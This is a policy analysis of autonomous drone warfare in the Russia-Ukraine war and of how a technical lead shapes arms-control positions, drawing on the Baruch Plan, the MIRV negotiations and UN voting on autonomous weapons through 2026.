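Russia and Ukraine can each examine the other's weapons after they land, so they don't have to infer each other's programmes from speeches and budgets. Since the full-scale invasion of February 2022, both have automated more of their drones' flying and aiming. By the summer of 2026, both were testing drones that choose their own targets.

### Jamming and its remedies

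Pilots steer most of the war's small drones by radio, using video that the drones send back. An enemy can jam this link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, and a drone that loses the link will usually miss or crash. In *Meatgrinder*, Watling and Reynolds (2023) of the Royal United Services Institute estimated that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front, and that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month.

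Developers on both sides responded to jamming by making drones less dependent on the radio link to the pilot. With final guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone for the last stretch, so a jammer beside the target no longer protects it. Other software lets a drone navigate without satellite signals. A person still chooses the target in both cases, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the US definition.

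The enemy can then jam a wider area. If the link fails before the pilot sees a target, the drone can attack only if it chooses one itself. Software that recognises targets from further away postpones this problem. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the software's range grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. But each time jammers reach further, letting drones choose their own targets becomes more attractive.

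Jamming doesn't make autonomy inevitable, because a drone can also trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and gives the enemy no signal to jam. In September, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that the share of drones with cables in Ukraine's National Guard had risen from about a fifth to 70%. A drone cannot fly further than its cable reaches, so cables don't help with long-range strikes. Over short distances, they solve the same problem as autonomy and keep a pilot in control.

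Faster attack drones add to the pressure for autonomy, because the less time a pilot has to steer an interceptor into its target, the more useful automatic guidance becomes. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia stepped up its air attacks with conventional and jet-powered drones while Ukraine developed interceptor drones. On 28 August 2026 Russia attacked with 96 strike drones, 70% of them jet-powered, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026).

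| Period | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Starts the war with a small drone industry | Turns to Iran for help with attack drones |
| 2023 | Loses about 10,000 drones a month | Fields Lancet drones that recognise targets late in their flight |
| 2024 | Starts buying 10,000 drones with AI functions | Begins wide use of fibre-optic drones |
| 2025 | Makes millions of drones, most of them new models | Tries out Svod, a system for managing battles |
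| January to June 2026 | Opens a military AI centre | Starts testing drones that choose targets in Zaporizhzhia |
| July and August 2026 | Confirms its own tests of such drones in Crimea | Kills three civilians with one, according to Ukrainian investigators |
| September 2026 | Shoots down 55% of jet drones | Plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 |

The last row relies on President Volodymyr Zelensky, who cited internal Russian documents for the spending plan (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

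### Production and hit rates

Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, according to CSIS. That year, its forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of 2024 production. Euromaidan Press' *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war* put 2025 production at more than four million. Pilots still flew most drones in June 2026, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026).

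The most widely quoted hit rates also come from CSIS, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but the midpoints of its ranges give a fivefold one. A hit here means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Some of the interviewees sell the technology.

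The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* gives a price of $50 to $100 for one company's guidance module. Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits its target 15% of the time, so that each hit costs about $3,300. If a $100 module raised the hit rate to 75%, each hit would cost $800. The module would pay for itself at any hit rate above 18%, so an army under pressure would buy it even if the manufacturers had greatly exaggerated its benefits.

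Other well-known statistics cover all drones, whether or not they are autonomous. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones accounted for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Fedorov had founded Ukraine's Army of Drones project and was promoting a new venture in military robots, so he had an interest in giving a high number. Zelensky announced in 2026 that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. Such operations need not involve autonomy, since people remotely controlled all the robots in a similar attack near Kharkiv in December 2024.

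### Drones that choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported that the drone had picked its final target by itself, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a person in the loop.

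The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals. Ukrainian investigators said that it had no antenna for contact with an operator and that its software showed which kinds of object it had been trained to attack. The newspaper's reporters photographed computers from two similar drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. The physical evidence from that drone therefore came through Ukrainian officials, who have reason to publicise Russian misconduct. Ukraine had reported similar wreckage before the attack, however, which supports their account.

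Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon also depends on what its operator did. Investigators think that someone programmed it to fly to a site such as the petrol station, where it chose what to hit, probably propane tanks. If the operator selected that particular station, the American directive might still class the drone as semi-autonomous, because a person had picked the specific group of targets it chose from. If the operator sent it to a district to search for anything resembling a fuel tank, it was autonomous by nearly any definition.

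Ukrainian engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about an earlier case, in which ten drones with no link to an operator attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in about 2024. He said crews who later flew over the area found that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. He is the only source for this account, and he works in the drone industry. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media shortly before the Zaporizhzhia findings appeared, called his account the only evidence that such drones had killed soldiers.

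Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets. Yet Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Danylo Tsvok, head of the ministry's AI centre, has said that human involvement could eventually slow decisions.

Both countries also use software that recommends targets to commanders, and both say that a person makes the decision. Marina Miron of King's College London told Al Jazeera that outsiders cannot find out how far this is true, and that commanders short of time often do what the AI suggests (interview republished in Dominican Republic Post, *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’*, 2026).

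Analysts describe the war very differently because they disagree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield in early 2025. In 2026, Blanchard wrote in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons were causing casualties in Ukraine every day. He works at SIPRI, which has long counted weapons by their autonomous functions. Under that broader approach, a drone that guides itself to a target may already be of concern.

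### What combat adds to rivalry

Combat gives developers data that peacetime rivals cannot easily obtain. The two armies launch thousands of drones a day, and many record what vehicles, trenches and soldiers look like under camouflage, in fog or through a damaged lens. Ukrainian developers have retrained publicly available AI models on frontline data, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. One Ukrainian system, Avengers, was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024, according to the defence ministry.

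This advantage doesn't last long without fresh data. CSIS found that recognition software needs constant updates because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. The data may also be of limited use elsewhere, since images of Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields do little to train a model to recognize ships in the Pacific. A state that leads because of combat data must therefore keep collecting it, which gives the state a reason, one that HMS Dreadnought's builders did not have, to keep developing its weapons.

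Weapons also change faster in war. Ukrainian companies can design, produce and field a new weapon in weeks, and most of the drones Ukraine planned to build in 2025 were models that had not existed a year earlier. For comparison, the Pentagon gave itself 18 to 24 months to field the drones in its Replicator programme, many of which already existed.

Armies at war tolerate failure rates that a peacetime ministry would find hard to justify. Ukraine used huge numbers of drones that missed four times out of five, because the drones were cheap and the alternative was often to send soldiers. Failures can still help the enemy. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia did not explode, and Ukrainian experts could examine their software because it was unencrypted.

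Stopping development also does more harm in wartime. A state that pauses in peacetime gives up an advantage it might need one day. If Ukraine stopped updating its drones, Russian jammers would defeat more of them within weeks, and more Ukrainian soldiers would have to do the drones' work. CSIS found that Ukrainian officers and officials see replacing soldiers with machines as a matter of survival, because Russia has many more people to draw on.

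A country under attack usually wants any weapon its enemy lacks, so war makes it much less likely that two states will both hold back. Their situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt, and better inspection would do little to change that.

### A late starter takes the lead

Ukraine was not an early developer of autonomous weapons. McAuliffe (2026) notes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that the country had only a nascent drone industry when the invasion began. Four years later, foreign companies were coming to Ukraine to test their AI systems in combat, and the government was sharing its battlefield data with allies.

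Russia's early start gave it surprisingly little advantage. The Soviet Union had built automatic air defences and tank protection decades before, but in 2022 Russia could not make large numbers of one-way attack drones and turned to Iran for help. Its skill with radar and missiles had not given it a cheap drone that could survive jamming. Ukraine's developers used open-source software and small, inexpensive chips, which supports Michael Horowitz's expectation that military uses of commercial AI would spread quickly.

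A state that started late can be under more pressure to develop a weapon than the states that started first. Ukraine had no lead to protect in 2022, but it had a larger enemy on its territory and too few soldiers. This pushed it to develop autonomous functions faster than fear of losing a lead has pushed most early developers. That fear can be weak when a state is not under attack, as the US Navy showed in 2016 when it turned the combat jet into a tanker.

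Ukraine has, however, begun to protect its lead. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, so Ukrainian companies encrypt the software to delay copying. Ukraine does fear being copied, but this fear arose after the decision to build the weapons, so it cannot explain that decision.

Other late starters may find it hard to repeat what Ukraine did, because foreign firms such as Palantir, an American data company, supplied it with software, and its forces relied heavily on Chinese commercial drones. Ukraine's lead is also limited to cheap drones with on-board guidance and the experience of using them. It does not extend to autonomous combat jets or submarines.

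A ceasefire would test Ukraine's motives for developing autonomous weapons better than the war has. If survival drives the programme, development should slow as the threat recedes, though it might not stop while Russia keeps its own drones. By then, domestic interests may also have grown strong enough to sustain it. Zelensky dismissed defence minister Fedorov in July 2026. Two months later, Fedorov announced an "Army of Robots", which he describes as an ecosystem of investment, production and research (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*).

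### How the lessons reach other states

Russia's partners learn from the war by helping to supply it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons and work together on weapons and on evading sanctions. By one estimate, about 80% of the essential electronics in Russia's drones come from China. North Korea has promised as many as 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that builds Iranian Shahed-type drones. Iran can study how its designs perform in Ukraine and improve the versions it gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

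Ukraine's partners gain access to wartime experience mainly through data and testing. Brave1 Dataroom, a Ukrainian government project, shares battlefield data with allied countries so they can train their software. Ukrainian troops also use foreign equipment, such as the American AI counter-drone system Merops, and the makers can learn from how it performs.

Militaries elsewhere saw drones prove effective in Ukraine and moved money into autonomous systems and defences against drones. American officials cited the war in their plans. AI-assisted weapons have also appeared in Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

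Hardware spreads more easily than current data and practical skill. The small Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars, and resellers sell it in Russia even though Nvidia doesn't. A buyer that doesn't get regular updates will have a drone trained on outdated camouflage.

People can take practical skills from a war to other groups, but this war's role in spreading them is easy to overstate. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and journalists later reported that cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteers to learn to fly drones. Kempkey and colleagues point out that most of the increase came before those reports. They also find that such groups have so far gained human skill from war zones, but not knowledge of AI.

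### From a smaller war to a race between great powers

Kempkey and colleagues published their paper in August 2026 to challenge the habit of studying AI and war almost entirely through conflict between great powers. They use "non-great-power conflict" for civil wars, proxy wars and wars in which at least one side is not a great power, so Ukraine's war with Russia qualifies. Their argument about weapons has two steps:

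1. Using AI-enabled weapons in such wars speeds up their development and spread.
2. This acceleration feeds arms races between great powers and so makes war between them more likely.

They consider the first step close to certain. In Ukraine, both sides have refined automatic targeting, navigation and countermeasures under conditions no test range can reproduce, and development cycles have shrunk from years to months. The spread of Iranian designs and several countries' increased spending on autonomous systems also support this view.

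They are much less sure of the second step. One argument for it is that leaders may conclude that AI favours the attacker and so fear waiting for a rival to strike. Faster weapons would also leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Arms races have also been associated with a markedly higher risk of war when the states involved were already rivals, as China and the United States are.

However, the war may have shown that cheap drones help the defender. Constant surveillance and drone attacks have caused very heavy losses in massed armoured assaults, and an attacker that expects such losses has less reason to start a war. Kempkey and colleagues also take seriously Paul Scharre's objection that military spending on AI is too low to count as an arms race, and they note that arms races often end without war. Some of the spending that looks like a response to Ukraine may be ordinary modernisation.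 They conclude that a higher risk of great-power war is plausible but uncertain, and that the increase may be modest.

Their second step is that lessons from Ukraine intensify competition between great powers, and that this competition then leads to war. The first claim is partly about budgets, and the evidence on budgets is fairly good. American officials have cited drone warfare while asking for far more money, although Congress has granted little of it. The second claim is much harder to establish, because no great powers have fought each other with these weapons.

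Only the claim about competition helps explain why early developers continue. The United States and Russia could both be spending more because of what they saw in Ukraine, even if neither became more likely to attack the other. But the kind of warfare they saw there may not favour the states that started first. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2026 assessment by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that cheaper and more capable uncrewed weapons could make quantity more valuable and favour industrial powers that can mass-produce them. China did not pioneer any of the older autonomous weapons, but it already makes most of the critical electronics in Russia's drones.

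## How a technical lead changes the treaty a state wants

Whether a state is ahead or behind affects which treaty it wants, as well as how much it builds. A freeze holds each side at its present level, while a ban removes the weapon from every side. Before anyone has built the weapon, the two have the same effect because everyone's level is zero. Once one state is ahead, a freeze preserves its lead and a ban removes it, so the leader tends to prefer a freeze and the follower a ban, even if both would like to stop racing.

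### Freeze, ban or no deal

Suppose the leader's autonomous weapons give it an advantage of 6 over the follower. Both states expect this gap to fall to 3 without a deal, and racing costs each state 2. The leader values an outcome at the size of the gap minus what it spends on racing. The follower counts the gap as a loss and also subtracts what it spends on racing.

| | Freeze | No deal | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
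| **Gap** | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| **Cost of racing to each side** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Value to the leader** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **Value to the follower** | −6 | −5 | 0 |

The follower would rather race than accept a freeze, and the leader would rather race than accept a ban, but both would gain from a treaty that fixed the gap between 1 and 5. The leader prefers any gap above 1 to racing, and the follower prefers any gap below 5. If they agreed on 3, the gap they expect from racing, each would save the 2 it would have spent on the race.

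In general, if both states expect a gap of E without a deal and each loses c by racing, both gain from any agreed gap between E − c and E + c. This range is 2c wide, or 4 in the example, however large the lead is. A lead therefore widens the difference between the treaties the two states prefer, but does not by itself rule out agreement.

The states' expectations do change where the range lies. In the next table, the present gap stays at 6 and the cost at 2. A negative gap means the follower is ahead.

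| Expected gap without a deal | Gaps both would accept | Who prefers a freeze to racing | Who prefers a ban to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 to 11 | Follower | Follower |
| 5 | 3 to 7 | Both | Follower |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | Leader | Follower |
| 1 | −1 to 3 | Leader | Both |

A leading state will refuse even a freeze if it expects its lead to grow a lot, but will accept a ban if it expects its lead to almost disappear. If the cost of racing rose from 2 to 4 in the original example, both states would prefer either treaty to a race.

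A state may reject a ban before anyone has built the weapon because it expects to lead. Suppose it expects a lead of 3 and subtracts 2 for the burden of racing. The race is then worth 1 to it, so it will turn down a ban worth 0. A 2017 essay in Time similarly argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would require states to give up something that might protect them, even if the weapons don't exist yet. Early talks are therefore more likely to succeed if no state is confident of winning the race.

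The example includes only the gap and the cost. It leaves out that fewer weapons might make both states safer, for instance by making an accidental war less likely. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer distinguishes three aims that states have in arms talks (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once.

A state that scraps its autonomous weapons under a ban still has engineers who know how to build them, so it keeps part of its lead. If that part were worth more than 1, the leader in the original example would accept a ban.

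### Obstacles to a compromise

States find it harder to compromise over something they can't divide. They can agree that one will keep 500 armed drones and the other 300, but they can't easily split a program that recognises targets, because a state that has it can copy it onto every drone it owns. If the only possible gaps are 0 and 6, no treaty about that weapon alone will suit both sides. They could still trade it against something else. In the original example, the follower would accept a freeze in return for a concession worth more than 1 on another weapon, and the leader would give up anything worth less than 5. The leader would accept a ban on similar terms, with the follower making the concession.

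Private information can also leave no room for a deal. Suppose each side has a secret project. The leader expects the gap to fall only to 5, while the follower expects to close it completely. With a racing cost of 2 each, the leader will insist on a gap of at least 3, and the follower will accept 2 at most. They can't agree if the leader's forecast is more than 4 above the follower's. Revealing the two projects might bring the forecasts together, but it would also help each side copy or counter the other's work. Claims alone aren't convincing, because a state can get better terms by exaggerating, as Khrushchev did about his missiles.

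States also fear cheating, since an agreed gap of 3 is worth little to the leader if the follower can secretly close it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this fear alone can't explain why agreements are rare, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. But they think inspectors would also learn things that would help the rival in an attack or an arms race. A state therefore has to reveal enough to reassure its rival without revealing so much that the rival would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

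Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Suppose that peace gives the two of them 100 to share over time. If relations break down into a war or an arms race, the monitoring state gets 50 and the other gets 40, or 70 if it has managed to arm first. Each attempt to arm costs it 1. If both states discount the future by 1% per round, Coe and Vaynman's formulas give these limits:

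| | Attempts succeed 20% of the time | Attempts succeed 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Lowest chance of detection that deters secret arming** | 37% | 71% |
| **Most that inspections can add to the monitoring state's 50 before it abandons the deal** | 5 | 2 |

The detection figures assume that inspectors learn nothing else of military value. A state that can arm quickly has to let its rival see more, but it also has more to lose if inspectors learn its military secrets.

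Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst at sites that hold other secrets, and for weapons that are small, quick to make and similar to civilian products. Autonomous drones fit this description well, and inspecting their software would expose how they work.

The amount of monitoring a treaty needs also depends on the limit it sets. A limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few illegal weapons matter more when nobody else has any. By the same reasoning, a ban on autonomous weapons would often need more intrusive inspections than a freeze. This puts the ban, which the follower prefers, at a disadvantage.

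Iraq is their most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the agency that both hid weapons and guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discussed the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. But Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so protecting Saddam may not have been its only reason for secrecy.

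Britain had a similar worry between the world wars, when the great powers discussed limits on their armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so France wanted inspections. The British Admiralty objected that inspectors would discover how low some of its stocks had fallen. If France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could watch in the shipyards without inspections.

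### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the financier and presidential adviser Bernard Baruch presented its proposal to a new UN commission on atomic energy. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its technical knowledge. Baruch also wanted violators to be punished swiftly, with no great power able to veto the punishment.

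Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with disarmament. The US ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith (1946), reported that the Soviet treaty would "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and require states to destroy their existing stocks. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), which takes the Soviet side, gives a three-month deadline.

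Neither plan would have left any state with atomic bombs, so the dispute was about what should happen first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its uranium mines and given up its bomb project while the United States still had its arsenal. Until its last stage, the plan would have worked much like a freeze. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

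Each side would also have had to trust the other to complete the later steps. Baruch left the timetable to a future charter, and made American disarmament depend on "our constitutional processes" and on controls that worked. He said a country needed "more than words" before it gave up "winning weapons". Soviet leaders could reasonably fear that the Americans would never judge the controls good enough. The Americans also had reason to fear that once their bombs were gone, the Soviet Union would lose interest in controls.

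Even complete disarmament would have left the Americans knowing how to build a bomb. Baruch thought another country might need several years to make one from scratch. His plan would have reduced this advantage by sharing knowledge and spreading atomic plants around the world, but that would have made cheating easier. He estimated that a state might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant.

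In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the US government's wartime research, predicted that the American lead in nuclear weapons would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A state that expects to lose its lead should want a treaty soon, while a rival that expects to catch up has a reason to wait. The Soviet Union kept working on its bomb throughout the talks and tested one in August 1949.

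The failure has several other explanations. An official history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, emphasises that the Soviet Union would not give up its veto. But when the UN commission voted on 31 December 1946, the Soviet Union abstained on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, which was an objection to the order of the plan's steps.

The United States also feared the Soviet army in Europe, because it was rapidly sending its own soldiers home. A ban on atomic bombs alone would have removed the American advantage and left the Soviet advantage in ground forces. President Truman refused to give up the bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had designed the American bombs.

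Coe and Vaynman emphasise secrecy. They quote a 1951 CIA report that concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union was a much more closed society, so it had even more to hide from inspectors.

Soviet leaders may not have wanted a deal on any terms. Papers from Stalin's archive, in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. If they had already decided to build a bomb, they could have demanded that the United States disarm first, since they would have lost nothing if it refused. The two proposals fit the positions of a leader and a follower, but they don't prove that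 a different order of steps would have led to an agreement.

### Multiple-warhead missiles

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, lets one missile deliver several nuclear warheads to different targets. The United States first tested the technology in August 1968. The Soviet Union had not yet tested it when the two countries opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) explains that accurate MIRVs gave an attacker a large advantage, because a few missiles could destroy many of the enemy's missiles in their silos.

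Satellites and radar could detect a test flight, but nobody could count the warheads inside a missile that was already in service. A ban that did not rely on inspectors therefore had to come before both sides had finished testing. In April 1970 each side made a proposal:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress by then** | Well into flight tests | No tests yet |
| **Proposed rule on testing** | Ban | Allow |
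| **Proposed rule on production** | Allow | Ban |
| **Proposed rule on deployment** | Ban | Ban |
| **On-site inspections** | Required | Rejected |

The American proposal would have let the United States stockpile thousands of warheads of a type it had already tested, while the Soviet Union could not begin testing. A member of the American delegation later told the broadcaster WGBH that this made the proposal plainly unacceptable. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up on testing while the Americans waited.

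A month earlier, Spiers (1970), a State Department official, had warned in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that the Soviet Union might reject a MIRV ban. The United States had tested enough to deploy MIRVs without further flights, so a ban could stop the Soviet Union from catching up. Spiers still favoured a ban, because the largest Soviet missile could carry seven times the payload of the American Minuteman. Without a ban, the United States would pull ahead in the early 1970s, but the Soviet Union could later fit far more warheads on each missile.

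States could have the same argument about autonomous weapons. Russia and Ukraine have already tested, in combat, drones that choose their own targets, so a ban on testing these drones would hurt them less than it would hurt a country that had not started, but a ban on using the drones would hurt them more.

Combining the two MIRV proposals would have stopped testing, production and deployment. The American delegation asked for permission to add a ban on production, but Washington refused. The delegate interviewed by WGBH said senior Soviet officials told him that their government would have agreed to a ban on testing, even though only the United States had tested a MIRV. Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, believed that the Soviet leaders were not ready for a MIRV ban, but nobody found out whether he was right because the White House would not let the delegation ask.

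If the Soviet officials were right, the follower was willing to accept something close to a freeze and the leader was not. That can happen when the leader expects its advantage to grow, as in the top row of the table of expectations. Nixon and Kissinger expected to gain from MIRVs. "We are not gonna freeze ourselves," Nixon told his military chiefs in August 1971 (quoted in Kieninger). In June 1972 Kissinger assured senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for five years even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

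By the spring of 1973 Kissinger was much less confident. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, he warned Nixon that unlimited Soviet MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. A complete freeze was now attractive. The United States would stop at 350 Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and 416 Poseidon submarine missiles, instead of the planned 550 and 496, and the Soviet Union would get no MIRVs. But Kissinger predicted that Moscow would answer with an equally one-sided demand, such as "that we tear down our MIRVs", and deadlock the talks.

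Kissinger also described a possible trade in which the United States would keep MIRVs on its land-based missiles, while the Soviet Union would have none on its own but could keep its advantage in the total number of missiles. Nixon approved it, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, rejected it in May 1973. That August Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

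Soviet engineers began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973, and the first missiles entered service in 1974. In November 1974 Brezhnev and Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, agreed in outline that each side could have 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. Like a ban, equal limits gave neither side a lead, and the United States accepted them once it saw its own lead disappearing. The limits did little to reduce the danger of a first strike. Disputes over bombers and cruise missiles kept Ford from turning the outline into a treaty. Kieninger says Brezhnev's reasons for agreeing are unclear and suggests that he may have wanted to help Ford against critics at home.

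The sequence fits the worked example well, but we can't use the example to measure how much either side expected to gain. Other explanations account for some of the same events. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper from May of that year, attributes the disagreement to verification. It says the United States wanted to ban the activities that were easiest to check, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban production and refused inspectors. This explanation is only partly convincing because, although a test ban was easier to check than a production ban, Spiers had warned that a ban on deployment alone would need highly intrusive inspections.

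The White House may not have cared much about inspections anyway. The State Department, the US arms control agency and Kissinger's scientific advisers all thought that the United States could monitor a MIRV ban without them. In Kieninger's account, Kissinger included inspections so that the Soviet Union would reject the proposal and Congress could not complain that Nixon had failed to make one. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from 1969 suggests that Nixon saw inspections as a bargaining chip. He told his advisers that "if you give it away get something for it". Either way, the proposal is weak evidence of what the United States would have accepted.

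Politics outside the arms talks also hindered them. Nixon wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War and tried to make progress on arms control depend on it. The Pentagon wanted to protect its MIRV programme from Congress. The main public argument for MIRVs was that they could overwhelm Soviet missile defences, so the deputy defence secretary noted that they would be easier to justify if Moscow kept some of those defences.

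Coe and Vaynman doubt that a desire for superiority is enough to prevent a deal, because a state that wants to stay ahead should still want to do so as cheaply as possible. The 1972 SALT agreement gives their view some support. According to the Defense Department's official history, it froze the number of missile launchers, where the Soviet Union led by about 1,600 to 1,054 on land, but did not limit MIRVs or warheads. This let the Soviet Union keep its lead in launchers and the United States its lead in warheads, while saving both some money.

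They credit satellites for this success because a similar American proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964, before satellites could reliably count missiles. Kieninger gives a simpler explanation for the 1964 failure, which is that the Soviet Union was behind and a freeze would have kept it there. By 1972 satellites had improved and the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles, so comparing the two negotiations can't show which change mattered more.

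## How governments' positions on autonomous weapons have moved since 2013

The gap between early developers of autonomous weapons and most other governments has widened since 2013, mainly because the other governments changed their positions. Dozens of states that once wanted only to talk now want to negotiate. If a technical lead makes a state want a weaker treaty, the early developers should also have become harder to satisfy as their programmes grew. Russia and Israel still oppose new binding rules. The United States never wanted a treaty either, and in 2025 it also began voting against UN resolutions that merely encouraged the talks.

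### From a proposed pause to a draft text

In 2013 a UN investigator, Christof Heyns, asked governments to stop developing, testing and deploying autonomous weapons until they had discussed them. Creutz recounts that governments preferred to hold that discussion in an arms control forum and settled on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Pakistan called for a ban that year, but few other governments did. In 2017 France and Germany proposed a political declaration instead of a treaty. In 2019 the CCW's expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain accountable for using them.

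Proposals then became more specific. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states suggested a "two-tier" approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bhatt and Bharadwaj, 2024) reports that in 2023 14 CCW members, most of them Latin American, submitted a complete draft protocol. From 2024 the expert group's Dutch chair worked on a "rolling text", a draft revised after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 states, that this text was a good enough basis for negotiations.

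Support kept growing over the next year. Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, counted more than 70 states behind the same idea by September 2026. The coalition's later counts are higher still:

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 | A draft protocol of their own |
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations based on the rolling text |
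| September 2026 | Over 70 | Negotiations based on the rolling text |
| November 2026, at the CCW conference | 98 | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one |
| November 2026, worldwide | 130 | A binding instrument |

Only the second and third rows measure the same thing, and they show real growth within a year. Jurist's figure of 98 includes states that were merely open to binding rules. The figure of 130, from *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), exceeds the CCW's membership of 128, so it must include countries that have no vote in Geneva. The coalition's director told Edwards that only about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument.

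### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its disarmament committee votes around the start of November, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later.

| Year | Committee: yes, no, abstain | Full Assembly: yes, no, abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
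| 2026 | 163 in favour | – |

The 2026 figure, from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, is a committee vote, so it is a rise from the earlier committee vote of 156, not a fall from the full Assembly's 164. Bhatt and Bharadwaj report five votes against the 2023 resolution in the full Assembly, but five is the committee count.

Human Rights Watch (2024) described the 166 votes in favour in December 2024 as a record and a sign of growing support. Most of the increase since 2023 came from higher turnout. Of the 167 states that took part in the final vote in 2023, 91% were in favour, compared with 90% of 184 states in 2024 and 93% in 2025. Overall support has therefore been broad and has hardly changed, so shifts by individual states are more informative than the totals.

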